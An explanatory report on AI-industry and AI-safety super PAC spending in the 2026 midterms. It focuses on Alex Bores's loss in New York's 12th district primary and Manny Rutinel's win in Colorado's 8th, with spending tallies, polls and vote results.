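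The amount of AI money spent to help Rutinel depends on which groups are counted. *AI leaders pour millions into 8th District primary* (Axios, 2026) reported that outside groups with ties to the tech industry had spent $5.5 million on television ads supporting him or attacking his main rival, Shannon Bird. More than half of that came from the Latino Victory Fund and its affiliate, the Latino Victory Project, which does not name its donors. Another $1.3 million came from Somos PAC, a Latino-led group that had received $2 million through a nonprofit from former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy.

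Axios linked this spending to Rutinel's support for AI regulation. That conclusion is reasonable for Larsen's super PAC, which focuses on AI, but weaker for the Latino groups, which exist to elect Latino candidates and had an obvious opportunity to do so in Colorado's most diverse district. A donor's career in technology does not show why they made a particular gift. Employees of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave $265,000 directly to Rutinel's campaign, subject to the ordinary contribution limits.

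After the primary, AI groups spent relatively little in Colorado. Super PACs had spent $18.9 million on the general election there by October 20, according to Pagosa Daily Post's *Millions from Musk, Super-PACS in Colorado 8th District Race* (2026), and most of it came from groups close to the two parties' leaders. The Public First network's $600,000 equals about 3% of that.

### Why the published totals differ

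News reports gave very different figures for AI spending in the midterms, partly because the same dollar can be counted more than once. White, in *Tech Influence Watch*, a tracker of crypto and AI money, warns readers not to add up what donors give, what PACs raise and what PACs spend. Suppose a donor gives $25 million to Leading the Future, which passes $10 million to Think Big, which buys $8 million of ads. Adding the three amounts gives $43 million, but only $8 million has gone into ads.

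The narrowest count covers only the two main networks' spending for and against federal candidates. According to PaidForPolitics, that total was $62.8 million, of which the Leading the Future network spent $36.0 million and the Public First network spent $26.8 million.

The $72.3 million that Gage reports comes from Transformer's tracker and covers spending through November 6. It consists of $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from groups that want stronger rules, including Guardrails Alliance. The industry figure looks too low. The Leading the Future network spent exactly that amount supporting candidates, so the tracker probably omits the $8.2 million the network spent against Bores. Adding it gives $80.5 million, close to the $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats that Stan took from White's tracker.

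None of these counts include state races, which AI super PACs were also trying to influence, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026). For example, Michigan Public reported that Google and Meta were both backing a super PAC focused on California legislative elections.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups, some of which had not yet spent it. White's $250 million is the combined spending of crypto and AI groups, including more than $64 million of crypto money in a single Senate race in Ohio.

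### Ads that seldom mentioned AI

Both networks largely avoided mentioning AI in their ads, according to a June news story that ArcaMax republished. They also mostly stayed out of each other's races, with Bores's race the main exception. Some ads did address AI. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) reported that Public First Action's first ad supported two bills from Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, one on children's online safety and one on a national AI framework.

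To influence AI policy, a super PAC of this kind tries to change who sits in Congress, so it may spend millions on ads about other subjects. If voters in a district care most about prices or immigration, an ad on those subjects is more likely to elect the network's candidate than an ad about safety reports from AI developers. Leading the Future also had another reason to avoid the subject of AI. Many voters disliked AI companies and their data centers, so an ad in favor of lighter regulation could have hurt the candidate it was supposed to help.

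One analyst told Fortune (2026) that PACs aim partly to help friends and hurt opponents, and partly to send a signal to other politicians. Those politicians read campaign finance filings even if voters do not, so a state senator thinking of sponsoring an AI bill would have known who paid for the ads against Bores, whatever the ads were about.

Crypto companies had used this approach in 2024. Their super PAC, Fairshake, built a very large fund, supported friendly candidates in both parties and attacked a few critics. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that Leading the Future's early fundraising had persuaded him to start donating to the other side. He feared that politicians would stop talking about AI if a rich and ruthless group might target them.

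### Was Anthropic buying rules that suit it?

Leading the Future accused "Anthropic and its allies" of starting the spending war. That is hard to accept, since Leading the Future was the first of the two networks and Public First's founders set out to counter it. Leading the Future's spokesperson told The New Republic that the network of Anthropic and its allies had put $21 million into supporting Bores through five "dark-money super PACs". The term "dark money" is partly fair. Super PACs must name their donors, but a donor can be a nonprofit, such as Public First Action, that keeps its own donors secret.

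Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter rules on money in politics, groups Anthropic with OpenAI, Andreessen and Horowitz as part of a very small group that stands to profit from AI and is spending heavily to influence how the government regulates it. On this view, a company should not be able to use its wealth to help choose the people who will regulate it, even if it prefers good rules. Molly White likewise told Michigan Public that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic".

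Anthropic's defenders can point to the restriction on its gifts and to the content of the laws. The heaviest duties in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act fall on Anthropic and other very large developers, not on most start-ups. Companies sometimes favor regulation because they can afford to comply and smaller competitors cannot, but that explanation fits these laws poorly.

The laws don't protect Anthropic from new competitors, but it could still benefit from them. It presents itself as careful, so it loses little when its rivals have to publish their safety plans too. Anthropic therefore has a conflict of interest.

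Support for regulation also came from outside Anthropic. Safety groups and individual donors, including a researcher at OpenAI, spent $48 million on candidates by mid-October, according to a count that Curi published. Public First Action does not have to disclose who paid for what, so nobody outside the group can work out how much of its election spending depended on Anthropic.

### Does Leading the Future support federal regulation?

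Bores told ABC News that a few Trump megadonors who had made billions from AI "don't think there should be any regulation of AI whatsoever". Leading the Future's spokesperson told The New Republic that "any claim that we oppose regulation is flat wrong" and that the group wanted a national framework. In October, the group argued that an AI law would need 60 votes in the Senate, so anyone serious about safety should be building a broad coalition.

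The network's endorsements give the denial some support. In May it backed three Democrats, Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres, who had all said AI needs regulation, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026). But politicians who say AI needs regulation can have very different laws in mind.

Build American AI, which is in the same network as Leading the Future, opposes state rules and has urged Congress to adopt a White House framework, published in March, that calls for preempting state AI laws, according to Common Dreams. Leading the Future says it supports some regulation, and its examples are protections for children and privacy. Neither covers the catastrophic risks addressed by SB 53 and the RAISE Act. If Congress adopted those protections and preempted the state laws on frontier models, the most capable models would be less regulated than before, even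 with a national law.

Bores's accusation was therefore too sweeping, but Leading the Future did not say in its reply which duties for developers of frontier models it would accept in a federal law. It would have to do so to show that it objects only to state-by-state rules. The only candidate it spent money attacking was Bores, even though New York had already amended his law to resemble California's.

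### What changed after June

By late October, the two networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries but only $8.5 million on the general election, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Sledge found that contested general-election races had received 5% of their direct spending. According to Stan, Leading the Future's network eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

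Sledge attributes the retreat to a public backlash that the New York primary helped set off. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign money, said the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Events at OpenAI fit this explanation. Brockman withdrew the second gift, and in October the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

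The Bores race makes the drop look larger than it was. Sledge counted $21.3 million from the two networks in that race, somewhat less than later filings show. Excluding that race, they spent $29.4 million on primaries, still more than three times the general-election figure. A group that wants friends in Congress also has good reason to spend early, because in most districts one party is so dominant that its primary decides who wins. The same aim explains the gifts to safe candidates in the fall. Sledge told The Intercept that the goal may have been to "buy themselves a few friends in Congress", since a few members can be enough to block a law.

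Leading the Future had spent less than its opponents expected, and safety advocates told Curi in October that they could fill the gap. In July, Carson had said that Public First planned to spend in 50 to 60 races by the end of the midterms, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Guardrails Alliance openly attacked candidates for their links to AI money. By the time Public First spent money to support Wiener and Rutinel in the fall, neither faced a campaign anything like the one Leading the Future had run against Bores.

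## How did Alex Bores lose in New York?

Alex Bores lost the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district by 4,303 votes out of nearly 108,000. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also supported the RAISE Act, so voters were not choosing between a supporter and an opponent of AI regulation. Nobody seems to have published an exit poll, and in a race this close several things could have made the difference. The neighborhood results point mostly to Lasher's local connections. He won the Upper West Side comfortably, along with many precincts on the Upper East Side, which Bores represents in the Assembly.

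### An open seat in Manhattan

Jerry Nadler, who had been in the House since 1992, announced in September 2025 that he would retire. He said the collapse of Joe Biden's 2024 campaign had convinced him it was time for someone younger. His district runs roughly from 14th Street to 110th Street, and Democrats have a seven-to-one advantage there, according to West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* (2026). A Democrat who won the seat could expect to keep it for a long time, so the race drew many candidates. Several dropped out before the primary, including Erik Bottcher, then on the City Council, and Liam Elkind, who had been challenging Nadler before the retirement; both endorsed Lasher. Eight names stayed on the ballot.

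Lasher was a first-term Assembly member from the Upper West Side who had worked for Nadler and former Mayor Michael Bloomberg, and had been Governor Hochul's director of policy. He pitched himself as the most experienced candidate, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026), although Bores had been in the Assembly two years longer. Fortune (2026) reported that Bores presented himself as a fresher face.

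In *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center*, Nichols (2026) described what the other candidates offered. George Conway, a former Republican lawyer, promised to hold President Trump accountable. Nina Schwalbe, a public health researcher, wanted to lower the eligibility age for Medicare in steps until the program covered everyone. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy with a large social media following, argued that he could reach young voters the party was losing.

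The leading candidates disagreed on little. When *The New Yorker* asked Bores to name a policy on which he and Lasher differed, he couldn't. Israel divided Democrats in other New York primaries that month, but according to Strauss, both Bores and Lasher called themselves pro-Israel and opposed its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who lives in the district and whose endorsement mattered elsewhere in the city, stayed out of the race.

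### Why Leading the Future chose Bores

Bores entered the race in October 2025 and raised $1.2 million on his first day. In November, a month before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Leading the Future announced that it would target him. Bores said the group's donors had pledged $10 million to stop him.

Morten Bay, a research fellow at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press shortly before the primary that the district was a poor choice for gaining a vote for light regulation. The district is very liberal, and Bores's main rival supported the same law. Bores's campaign thought the real audience was other politicians. "They want to send a message to any member of Congress," his strategist Alyssa Cass told The New Republic.

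Leading the Future gave a different reason. Its co-leader Josh Vlasto said Bores's bill would "hand AI oversight to Albany bureaucrats" when the country needed national solutions. But *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that the group had accepted the amended RAISE Act, and it still kept attacking Bores. Those continued attacks fit Cass's explanation better than Vlasto's.

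### The Palantir ads

The best-known attack ads were about immigration. Think Big, Leading the Future's arm for Democratic races, spent nearly $120,000 on a first ad against Bores in December 2025 and $326,000 on a second in January, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026). The second ad said he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars at Palantir building and selling technology for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. The narrator of one of the ads said, "ICE is powered by Bores' tech. Manhattan is smarter than that," according to Wright's *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*.

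This was a serious charge because federal agents had just killed two people in Minneapolis. Most of the candidates, including Bores, wanted to abolish ICE, and Lasher went to Minneapolis that weekend to join the protests.

Bores's lawyers sent Think Big a letter demanding that it stop running the ad, which they called false and defamatory. Vlasto refused and told Bores to disclose everything he had done at Palantir.

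City & State's *Alex Bores' work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance* (2026) reported that Bores joined Palantir in November 2014 and left in March 2019, and that by then he was one of a few people leading its work for the federal government. Palantir had a contract with ICE throughout those years. Bores said he never worked on it and that he refused a request to add immigration work to a Justice Department contract he did work on. Nobody has published evidence that he built anything for ICE, so the ad claimed more than its makers could show.

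The timing also weakens Bores's own account of why he left. In 2022 he said he quit when Palantir decided to renew the ICE contract without the safeguards he had recommended, but the company renewed it in August 2019, five months after he left for a job at another software company. Cass said Bores had expected the renewal. People inside and outside Palantir had been objecting to the contract for about two years by then, and Bores gave no details of how he had objected internally, apart from conversations with colleagues.

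Bores faced another problem in February, when Bloomberg Government's *NY Congressional Candidate Faced Palantir Sexual Comments Claim* (2026) reported a complaint about him from his time at Palantir. Bloomberg also published accounts of his departure that conflicted with his own, and he disputed them.

Bores's campaign pointed out the irony of the ads, since one of Leading the Future's reported donors was Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir. Vlasto answered that Lonsdale had given to the network's Republican arm, not to Think Big.

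No one has published a count of how many of the race's ads mentioned AI. The Palantir ads shown to Manhattan voters were about deportations, which fit the two networks' habit of avoiding AI in their ads. Vlasto did discuss AI law with reporters.

### Help arrives for Bores

Bores had little outside help for the first few months. Think Big had already spent $1.1 million against him by February 19, when the Public First network was making its first purchase, for $450,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

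The balance of spending then reversed in Bores's favor. By early June, four super PACs had spent $6.5 million to support him or attack his opponents. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts the final figure at about $19 million. On these figures, roughly two-thirds of the money for Bores arrived in the last few weeks. The press covered who was paying for the ads much more than what was in them.

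Bores himself talked about AI a great deal. In April he proposed an "AI dividend" to share the technology's gains with the public if it displaced large numbers of workers, as Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) reported. He also used the attacks to argue to voters that a vote for his opponents was a vote for unregulated AI.

Bores's opponents criticized him over the money that came in late to support him. "You're in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic," Schlossberg told him at a debate. Schlossberg and Lasher also said Bores would be a puppet of the cryptocurrency industry, because Chris Larsen had pledged $3.5 million to help him. Bores replied that the race was between two ideologies, one of which wanted to regulate the powerful. His reply described the two networks reasonably well, but not the contest between him and Lasher.

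### Lasher's record on AI

Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act in the Assembly and supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). He had much less to do with the act than Bores did, but both supported regulating the largest AI developers, the issue that mattered to the super PACs.

Public First's co-founder, Brad Carson, told Brown and colleagues a week before the vote that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and added, "We win either way." Still, his network had reasons for spending $15 million on the race. Bores would have arrived in Congress as an expert on AI law with a strong reason to make it a priority, which might not be true of Lasher. A Bores victory would also have shown other politicians that they could survive an attack by Leading the Future.

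Bores had the longer record on technology. He also co-sponsored a one-year moratorium on new data centers in New York, which the legislature passed in early June, and a bill requiring companies that make synthetic genes to screen orders for dangerous pathogens. He argued that a vote for anyone else was a vote for unregulated AI. This was unfair to Lasher, though Lasher had the support of Hochul, who had weakened the RAISE Act before signing it.

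### What the polls showed

Ten published polls covered the primary between February and May. All the figures are percentages of likely voters.

| Dates (2026) | Pollster | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 4–9 | Schoen Cooperman | 9 | 8 | 23 | 16 | 33 |
| February 22–25 | Schoen Cooperman | 11 | 6 | 23 | 13 | 36 |
| February 26–27 | Public Policy Polling | 20 | 19 | 18 | 13 | 30 |
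| February 25–March 2 | GQR | 11 | 11 | 25 | 16 | 33 |
| March 9–13 | Hart Research | 19 | 14 | 22 | 10 | 31 |
| April 16–22 | Honan Strategy Group | 19 | 28 | 20 | 9 | 23 |
| May 6–9 | Hart Research | 21 | 20 | 17 | 10 | 28 |
| May 12–14 | GQR | 26 | 23 | 14 | 17 | 20, including other candidates |
| May 11–15 | Tavern Research | 20 | 16 | 17 | 9 | 28 |
| May 16–17 | Emerson College | 20 | 22 | 11 | 10 | 32 |

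Democratic firms ran all of these polls except Emerson's. Such firms often work for a candidate or an ally, and their results sometimes differed widely within the same week. In late February, Lasher had 6% in one poll and 19% in another. Comparing two polls by the same firm is safer. In GQR's polls, Bores rose from 11% to 26% between early March and mid-May, Lasher rose from 11% to 23%, and Schlossberg fell from 25% to 14%. Hart's two polls showed smaller shifts in the same directions.

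Schlossberg probably led at first because people knew the Kennedy name. By May the race was close between Bores and Lasher, with more than a quarter of voters undecided in most polls. No published poll appears to cover the last five weeks, when much of the advertising ran.

### The result

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Micah Lasher | 41,940 | 38.9% |
| Alex Bores | 37,637 | 34.9% |
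| Jack Schlossberg | 11,719 | 10.9% |
| Nina Schwalbe | 7,819 | 7.2% |
| George Conway | 6,588 | 6.1% |
| Three others and write-ins | 2,187 | 2.0% |

The Associated Press called the race for Lasher shortly after 10 p.m. on June 23. Compared with the Emerson poll, Lasher had gained 17 points and Bores 15, so late deciders seem to have split almost evenly between them. The poll's margin of error was nearly five points, too large to tell who did better in the final weeks.

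### Did the attack ads beat him?

Leading the Future spent $8.2 million, about $76 for every ballot cast in the primary. Bores would have won if 2,152 of Lasher's voters had chosen him instead. A campaign of that size could easily have changed that many people's minds, so the ads may be why he lost.

There is little evidence that the attack ads caused Bores's loss. His support roughly doubled in GQR's polls while the ads were running. On primary day he did best in the younger parts of the district, including Kips Bay and Hudson Yards, where an ad linking a candidate to deportations might be expected to hurt him most. His supporters spent $19 million, or about $500 for each vote he received, which was more than twice what his attackers spent.

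Some of Bores's allies think the attacks helped him. WNYC's *How Big AI money is shaping the marquee Manhattan congressional primary* suggested that by attacking him first, his opponents may have raised an obscure candidate's profile and made him look like a champion of AI regulation. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat".

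Calvin is probably right that the attacks gave Bores national attention and brought in donors. Larsen said he got involved because of the threat to make examples of candidates. The polls give less support to the rest of the argument. The earliest of the ten polls, which had Bores at 9%, dates from two months after the first attack ad, so it can't show his support before the attacks. Lasher's support then grew about as fast as Bores's, though the AI industry didn't attack Lasher. Both men were little known in the winter and would have gained support as the campaign went on.

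### Was the tech money a liability?

Voters may also have tired of both AI camps. Bores's rivals hoped so, and Lasher's victory speech suggests he thought the message had worked. "I have some news for the two big AI companies," he told supporters, and promised not to take his cues from either.

This explanation has some appeal because the money spent for Bores undercut his best campaign story, that he was an underdog under attack from billionaires. That was true through the winter, but by June billionaires were backing him too, and he had more outside money behind him than any other candidate. Voters who disliked the donors attacking him had some reason to dislike his supporters as well.

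Yet Lasher also had a billionaire backer in Bloomberg, who funded Stand For New York, a super PAC supporting Lasher, with $10 million, according to Rogelberg. Voters could not punish big money by choosing Lasher over Bores, unless they objected to AI and crypto money in particular. Schlossberg attacked Bores's backers as sharply as anyone but finished with less than half the support he had in February. No pollster asked voters whether the donors had affected their choice, so the effect on Bores could have been large or close to nothing.

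National polling suggests that few people based their vote on AI. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked more than 6,000 Americans about 39 issues, and AI ranked 29th in importance, although it had risen faster than any other issue. Voters in the 12th district had heard far more about AI than most Americans, but even there the race was mainly about who would best oppose Trump, as City & State had predicted in January.

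### Lasher's local ties

The geography of the vote is the best clue to why Bores lost. Manhattan politicians have long treated the Upper West Side and the Upper East Side as rival bases. In 2022, redistricting forced two incumbents into the same primary, and Nadler of the West Side beat Carolyn Maloney of the East Side. Our Town's *Will NY-12’s Democratic Primary Be Another Battle* (2026) reported a week before the vote that the West Side had recently won such contests but that the crowded field might change that.

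In 2026, Lasher inherited Nadler's base west of Central Park, and Bores had Maloney's support. Nadler had endorsed Lasher on February 9, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D)* (2026). Lasher won the Upper West Side by a wide margin, as expected, and also took many precincts east of the park that observers had expected to go to Bores. Bores did well in Midtown and in neighborhoods with younger residents, but not well enough to make up for losing so much of the area around his Assembly district.

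Endorsements are one plausible reason Bores lost. The governor, the retiring congressman, the city comptroller, the Manhattan borough president and several council members backed Lasher. So did many of the district's Democratic clubs, whose members go door to door and tend to vote in primaries. Bores's supporters included the city's teachers' union and District Council 37, the city's largest union of municipal workers. But as of February, only 12% of his contributions had come from inside the district.

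Comptroller Mark Levine, a Lasher supporter, told the crowd at Lasher's victory party, "They said that experience doesn't matter anymore in Democratic politics ..." according to West Side Spirit. But elsewhere in the city that night, all three insurgents backed by Mamdani won their congressional primaries, two of them against incumbents, The Nation (2026) reported. The 12th district had no comparable candidate from the party's left, so voters who wanted to reject the party establishment had no obvious choice.

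Local ties explain the map better than the other theories, but they don't rule those theories out. Some of Lasher's East Side voters may have chosen him after seeing the Palantir ads. Older voters watch more television, and the neighborhoods where Bores did worse than expected have older residents than the ones he won.

### Did the crowded field cost Bores the race?

About 26% of voters chose someone other than Lasher or Bores. New York City lets voters rank candidates in primaries for city offices but not for Congress, so these votes had no effect on which of the two leaders won.

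If the other candidates had dropped out and their supporters had all still voted, Bores would have needed about 58% of them to catch Lasher, which is possible. Some of Schlossberg's younger supporters might have preferred Bores, who was doing well with young voters. The preferences of Conway's and Schwalbe's voters are harder to guess. The published figures don't show second choices, and two of the candidates who withdrew early, Bottcher and Elkind, directed their supporters to Lasher. A smaller field might just as well have increased Lasher's margin.

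### What happened after the primary

Bores conceded within minutes of the race being called. When someone at his party started to boo Lasher's name, Bores stopped them with a laugh and said Lasher would represent the district well. "While we came up short, we made a mark that won't soon be forgotten," he said, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026).

Leading the Future did not celebrate in public. When asked about the loss, Vlasto said only that the group would keep supporting candidates who wanted a national framework for AI "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took this restraint as an admission that the group hadn't caused the defeat. The group may equally have been tactful, since the winner supported the law that had made Bores a target.

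Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thought neither network had got what it wanted. He told Rogelberg that Leading the Future had failed to keep a supporter of AI regulation out of the seat, and that Public First had failed to elect a champion it could boast about. Carson had already said that his side would win either way. He may be right about the district's vote in Congress, because Lasher promised after the primary to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores.

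Lasher easily beat the Republican, Caroline Shinkle, in November and takes office on January 3, 2027. Bores went back to the Assembly, where his two-year term runs until the end of December.

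## How did Manny Rutinel win in Colorado?

Manny Rutinel beat the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, by almost 15 percentage points in a district where the previous two winners had each won by less than one point. He campaigned mainly on living costs, health care and immigration enforcement. The Colorado AI Act rarely came up in public, but it is probably one reason that groups concerned with AI paid for about half of the outside advertising that helped him in the Democratic primary.

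### A district either party could win

Colorado gained an eighth seat in the House after the 2020 census. The new district stretches northeast from the Denver suburbs to Greeley (CPR News, 2026) and covers parts of Adams, Larimer and Weld counties. It has the largest Latino population of any district in the state, at about 40% of its residents. Weld County produces most of Colorado's oil, and ranches and other livestock businesses in the district brought in roughly $1.2 billion in 2022.

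| Year | Democrat | Republican | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Yadira Caraveo, 48.4% | Barbara Kirkmeyer, 47.7% | Democrat by 0.7 points |
| 2024 | Yadira Caraveo, 48.2% | Gabe Evans, 49.0% | Republican by 0.8 points |
| 2026 | Manny Rutinel, 55.5% | Gabe Evans, 40.6% | Democrat by 14.9 points |

Evans, an Army veteran and former police officer, was a member of the Colorado House when he unseated Caraveo in 2024. CPR News reported in *Republican Gabe Evans wins Colorado's 8th Congressional District* (2024) that he led by 2,596 votes in the unofficial count. President Trump won the district that year by less than two points, according to Ballotpedia's *Incumbent Gabe Evans (R) and Manny Rutinel (D) are running* (2026). Evans had no challenger in the 2026 Republican primary.

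Democrats needed to gain only three seats to take the House, and this seat was one of their ten best chances, according to Erin Covey of the Cook Political Report, which forecasts elections. Unaffiliated voters make up 44% of the district's electorate, more than the members of either party. Many Democrats therefore cared as much about who could beat Evans as about how the candidates differed.

### Rutinel against Shannon Bird

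Rutinel's main rival was Shannon Bird, a former corporate lawyer and Westminster city council member who had served in the Colorado House since 2019. She resigned in January 2026 to campaign. Rutinel was 31 and Bird was 57. A third Democrat, the former Marine Evan Munsing, dropped out on May 27, too late to take his name off the ballot.

Rutinel and Bird disagreed about the AI act. Bird had opposed it in 2024, saying it went too far and would stifle innovation in Colorado, Axios reported. Colorado's Democratic primary therefore offered a clearer choice on AI law than New York's, where Bores and Lasher had both supported the RAISE Act. But Rutinel and Bird spent far more time on immigration.

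The day after Munsing withdrew, Rutinel and Bird met in Greeley for their first major debate. Rutinel opened by attacking one of Bird's 2025 votes, according to Axios' *Rutinel and Bird take a negative race face-to-face* (2026), and the two then argued repeatedly over each other's immigration records. They did so again in a televised debate in June, which the Denver Gazette's *Sparks fly in debate between Democrats in Colorado’s 8th CD primary* called "feisty".

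Bird had sided with Republicans against two bills that would have further limited state and local cooperation with federal immigration authorities. A Rutinel ad accused her of voting to "let ICE raid our schools and hospitals". This overstated her record, because voting against new limits on cooperation is different from voting for raids. Bird answered that she had cosponsored a legal defense fund for immigrants in 2021, and said she would work in Congress to keep immigration agents out of schools, hospitals and courthouses and require them to wear body cameras.

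Rutinel and Bird also differed on guns. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that Bird was one of nine Colorado House Democrats who voted against a 2024 bill to ban the sale of what it called assault weapons. Rutinel cosponsored the bill. His positions on guns and immigration were closer than Bird's to those of the voters who usually decide a Democratic primary.

Bird argued that Rutinel would lose in November. Rutinel had worked as an environmental lawyer and had campaigned against the meat and dairy industries as a student, which Covey thought gave Republicans "a strong line of attack" in a farming district. Bird used Covey's analysis to argue that national Republicans were eager to run against him. Rutinel told The Colorado Sun that he opposed bad actors in those industries, not the industries as a whole. Ballotpedia's *Manny Rutinel defeats Shannon Bird in the Democratic primary* named Bird's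 immigration votes and Rutinel's views on ranching as central issues and did not mention the AI act.

*Manny Rutinel wins Democratic primary for Colorado House seat* (Downs, 2026) reports that Rutinel led 60.6% to 34.6% with 82% of the vote counted when the Associated Press called the race. Some of Bird's supporters still expected him to lose in November. One told CPR News, "I don't think he's got the chops."

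### Public First's undisclosed $2 million

Super PACs spent more than $5 million to help Rutinel in the primary and more than $1.5 million to help Bird, according to News From The States' *Manny Rutinel wins Democratic primary in Colorado's 8th Congressional District*. Much of Bird's support came from groups that work to elect women or protect abortion rights. Latino Victory Fund, the super PAC that spent the most for Rutinel, put $1 million into ads supporting him and another $1 million into ads against Bird.

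Public First Action had given the fund $2 million. Voters learned this only after the primary, when Transformer published *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC*. The transfer was legal, and the fund did not have to report it to the Federal Election Commission until July. Shanna Ports of the Campaign Legal Center, who did not know which groups were involved, said the method resembled other tactics for hiding the source of money until after an election.

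Public First's spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, confirmed the gift but said the group "did not pay for any particular expenditures" and left the choice of ads to the fund. The fund had its own reasons to help Rutinel, whom it had endorsed in October 2025. But it did not begin airing ads for him until June 9, and it spent about as much on the race as Public First had given it. Without the gift, the fund's ad campaign would probably have been much smaller.

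The $2 million transfer also brings the Public First network's contribution to the race to about $2.6 million. The network's own super PACs reported spending the other $600,000, all of it against Evans in the general election. Chris Larsen's super PAC, You Can Push Back, spent another $977,000, nearly all of it by early June, according to its filing (2026). Counting the transfer and the super PAC's spending, groups focused on AI policy put nearly $3 million into helping Rutinel win the primary.

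This kind of money doesn't appear in counts that rely on what each super PAC says it bought. In July, the tracker run by Molly White's newsletter, Citation Needed, still listed Larsen's group as the only AI committee active in the race.

Public First had practical reasons to work through the fund. Ports pointed out that a group such as the Latino Victory Fund may be better at getting its supporters to vote, which matters in a district that is 40% Latino. House Majority PAC, the Democrats' main super PAC for House races, had also discouraged the leading AI groups from spending in the district, according to a *New York Times* report that Transformer cited. Bird was already attacking Rutinel's tech donors, and said in a statement to Axios a week before the vote, "Our district isn't for sale." The $2 million would have strengthened her attack if voters had known about it.

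The money probably did not decide the primary. Polls were mixed, but bettors on the prediction market Kalshi had made Rutinel the favorite in December, six months before the fund's first ad. He led by 26 points when the Associated Press called the race, so three weeks of advertising would have had to sway a very large number of voters to change the winner. The ads may still have widened his margin, and an early lead on a betting market is weak evidence of how people would have voted without them.

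### Why Public First backed him

Public First confirmed the payment in a statement to Transformer but did not publicly explain why it chose Rutinel. The closest it came to an explanation was on the day of the primary, when its co-founder Brad Carson announced how much the group had raised and said that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards", as Axios reported. Carson was describing the group's general purpose and did not mention Rutinel.

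Rutinel fit that purpose. Besides the Colorado AI Act, he sponsored a 2025 bill to protect whistleblowers at companies that develop frontier models. The bill did not pass, but it may have mattered to Public First as much as the Colorado AI Act because, unlike that law, it was aimed at frontier model developers, as SB 53 and the RAISE Act are.

Transformer reported that Rutinel also had ties to the AI safety movement and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many effective altruists prioritize reducing the risks of advanced AI or the suffering of farmed animals, and Rutinel had worked on animal welfare for years. In January 2026, a post on effective altruism's main online forum recommended supporting him because of that work. Anthropic employees gave his campaign more than $160,000, well over half of what it received from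 people at AI companies.

These links make it hard to say how much of his support was a reward for the Colorado law. A donor who cared mainly about farmed animals, or who wanted a member of Congress familiar with AI risk, could have backed Rutinel without thinking highly of the law, which covers hiring and lending.

### Leading the Future stayed away

The Leading the Future network reported no spending against Rutinel in the primary or the general election. The July tracker also showed no spending for Bird, although she was an obvious candidate for the network to support. Bird, a Democrat, had opposed the AI act because she thought it would hurt innovation. A few days before the Colorado vote, Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Fortune that New York's 12th was still the only race in the country where the two sides had fought each other.

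The network does not seem to have said why. House Majority PAC's warning may have been enough, since a group that wants Democratic friends in Congress has good reason not to anger the party's main House super PAC over a seat that could decide the majority. The Colorado AI Act was also no longer much of a threat. By the time most primary voters received their ballots, the legislature had replaced it with a weaker law, and a court order was blocking enforcement. Punishing one of the act's sponsors would have warned other legislators, as the attacks on Bores were meant to, but the industry already had most of what it wanted in Colorado.

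### The campaign against Evans

After the primary, Rutinel put more emphasis on the cost of living. In April, his campaign's *Manny Rutinel Media Kit* (2026) had described him as a legislator leading the fight against Trump's attacks on democracy and immigrant communities. By September, he was promising on his campaign's homepage, *Manny Rutinel for Congress*, to "lower costs, take on corruption, and fight for working families like mine." Robert Pruehs, a political scientist at Metropolitan State University of Denver, had predicted this kind of change, telling The Denver Post that Democrats could take positions on the left until the primary but would then have to move toward the middle to win independents.

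Rutinel's life story suited a campaign about costs. On the homepage, he wrote that he grew up filling out forms for food stamps and Medicaid, public health insurance for people with low incomes, and that the bank foreclosed on his family's home during the Great Recession. He worked at McDonald's through high school and sold plasma to help pay the bills. He accused Trump and Evans of destroying the programs his family had relied on. In *Democrat Manny Rutinel Flips Colorado House Seat Blue*, an election-night report for the conservative site Townhall, Arcand (2026) also named health care and support for families as Rutinel's main themes. Rutinel also kept criticizing ICE.

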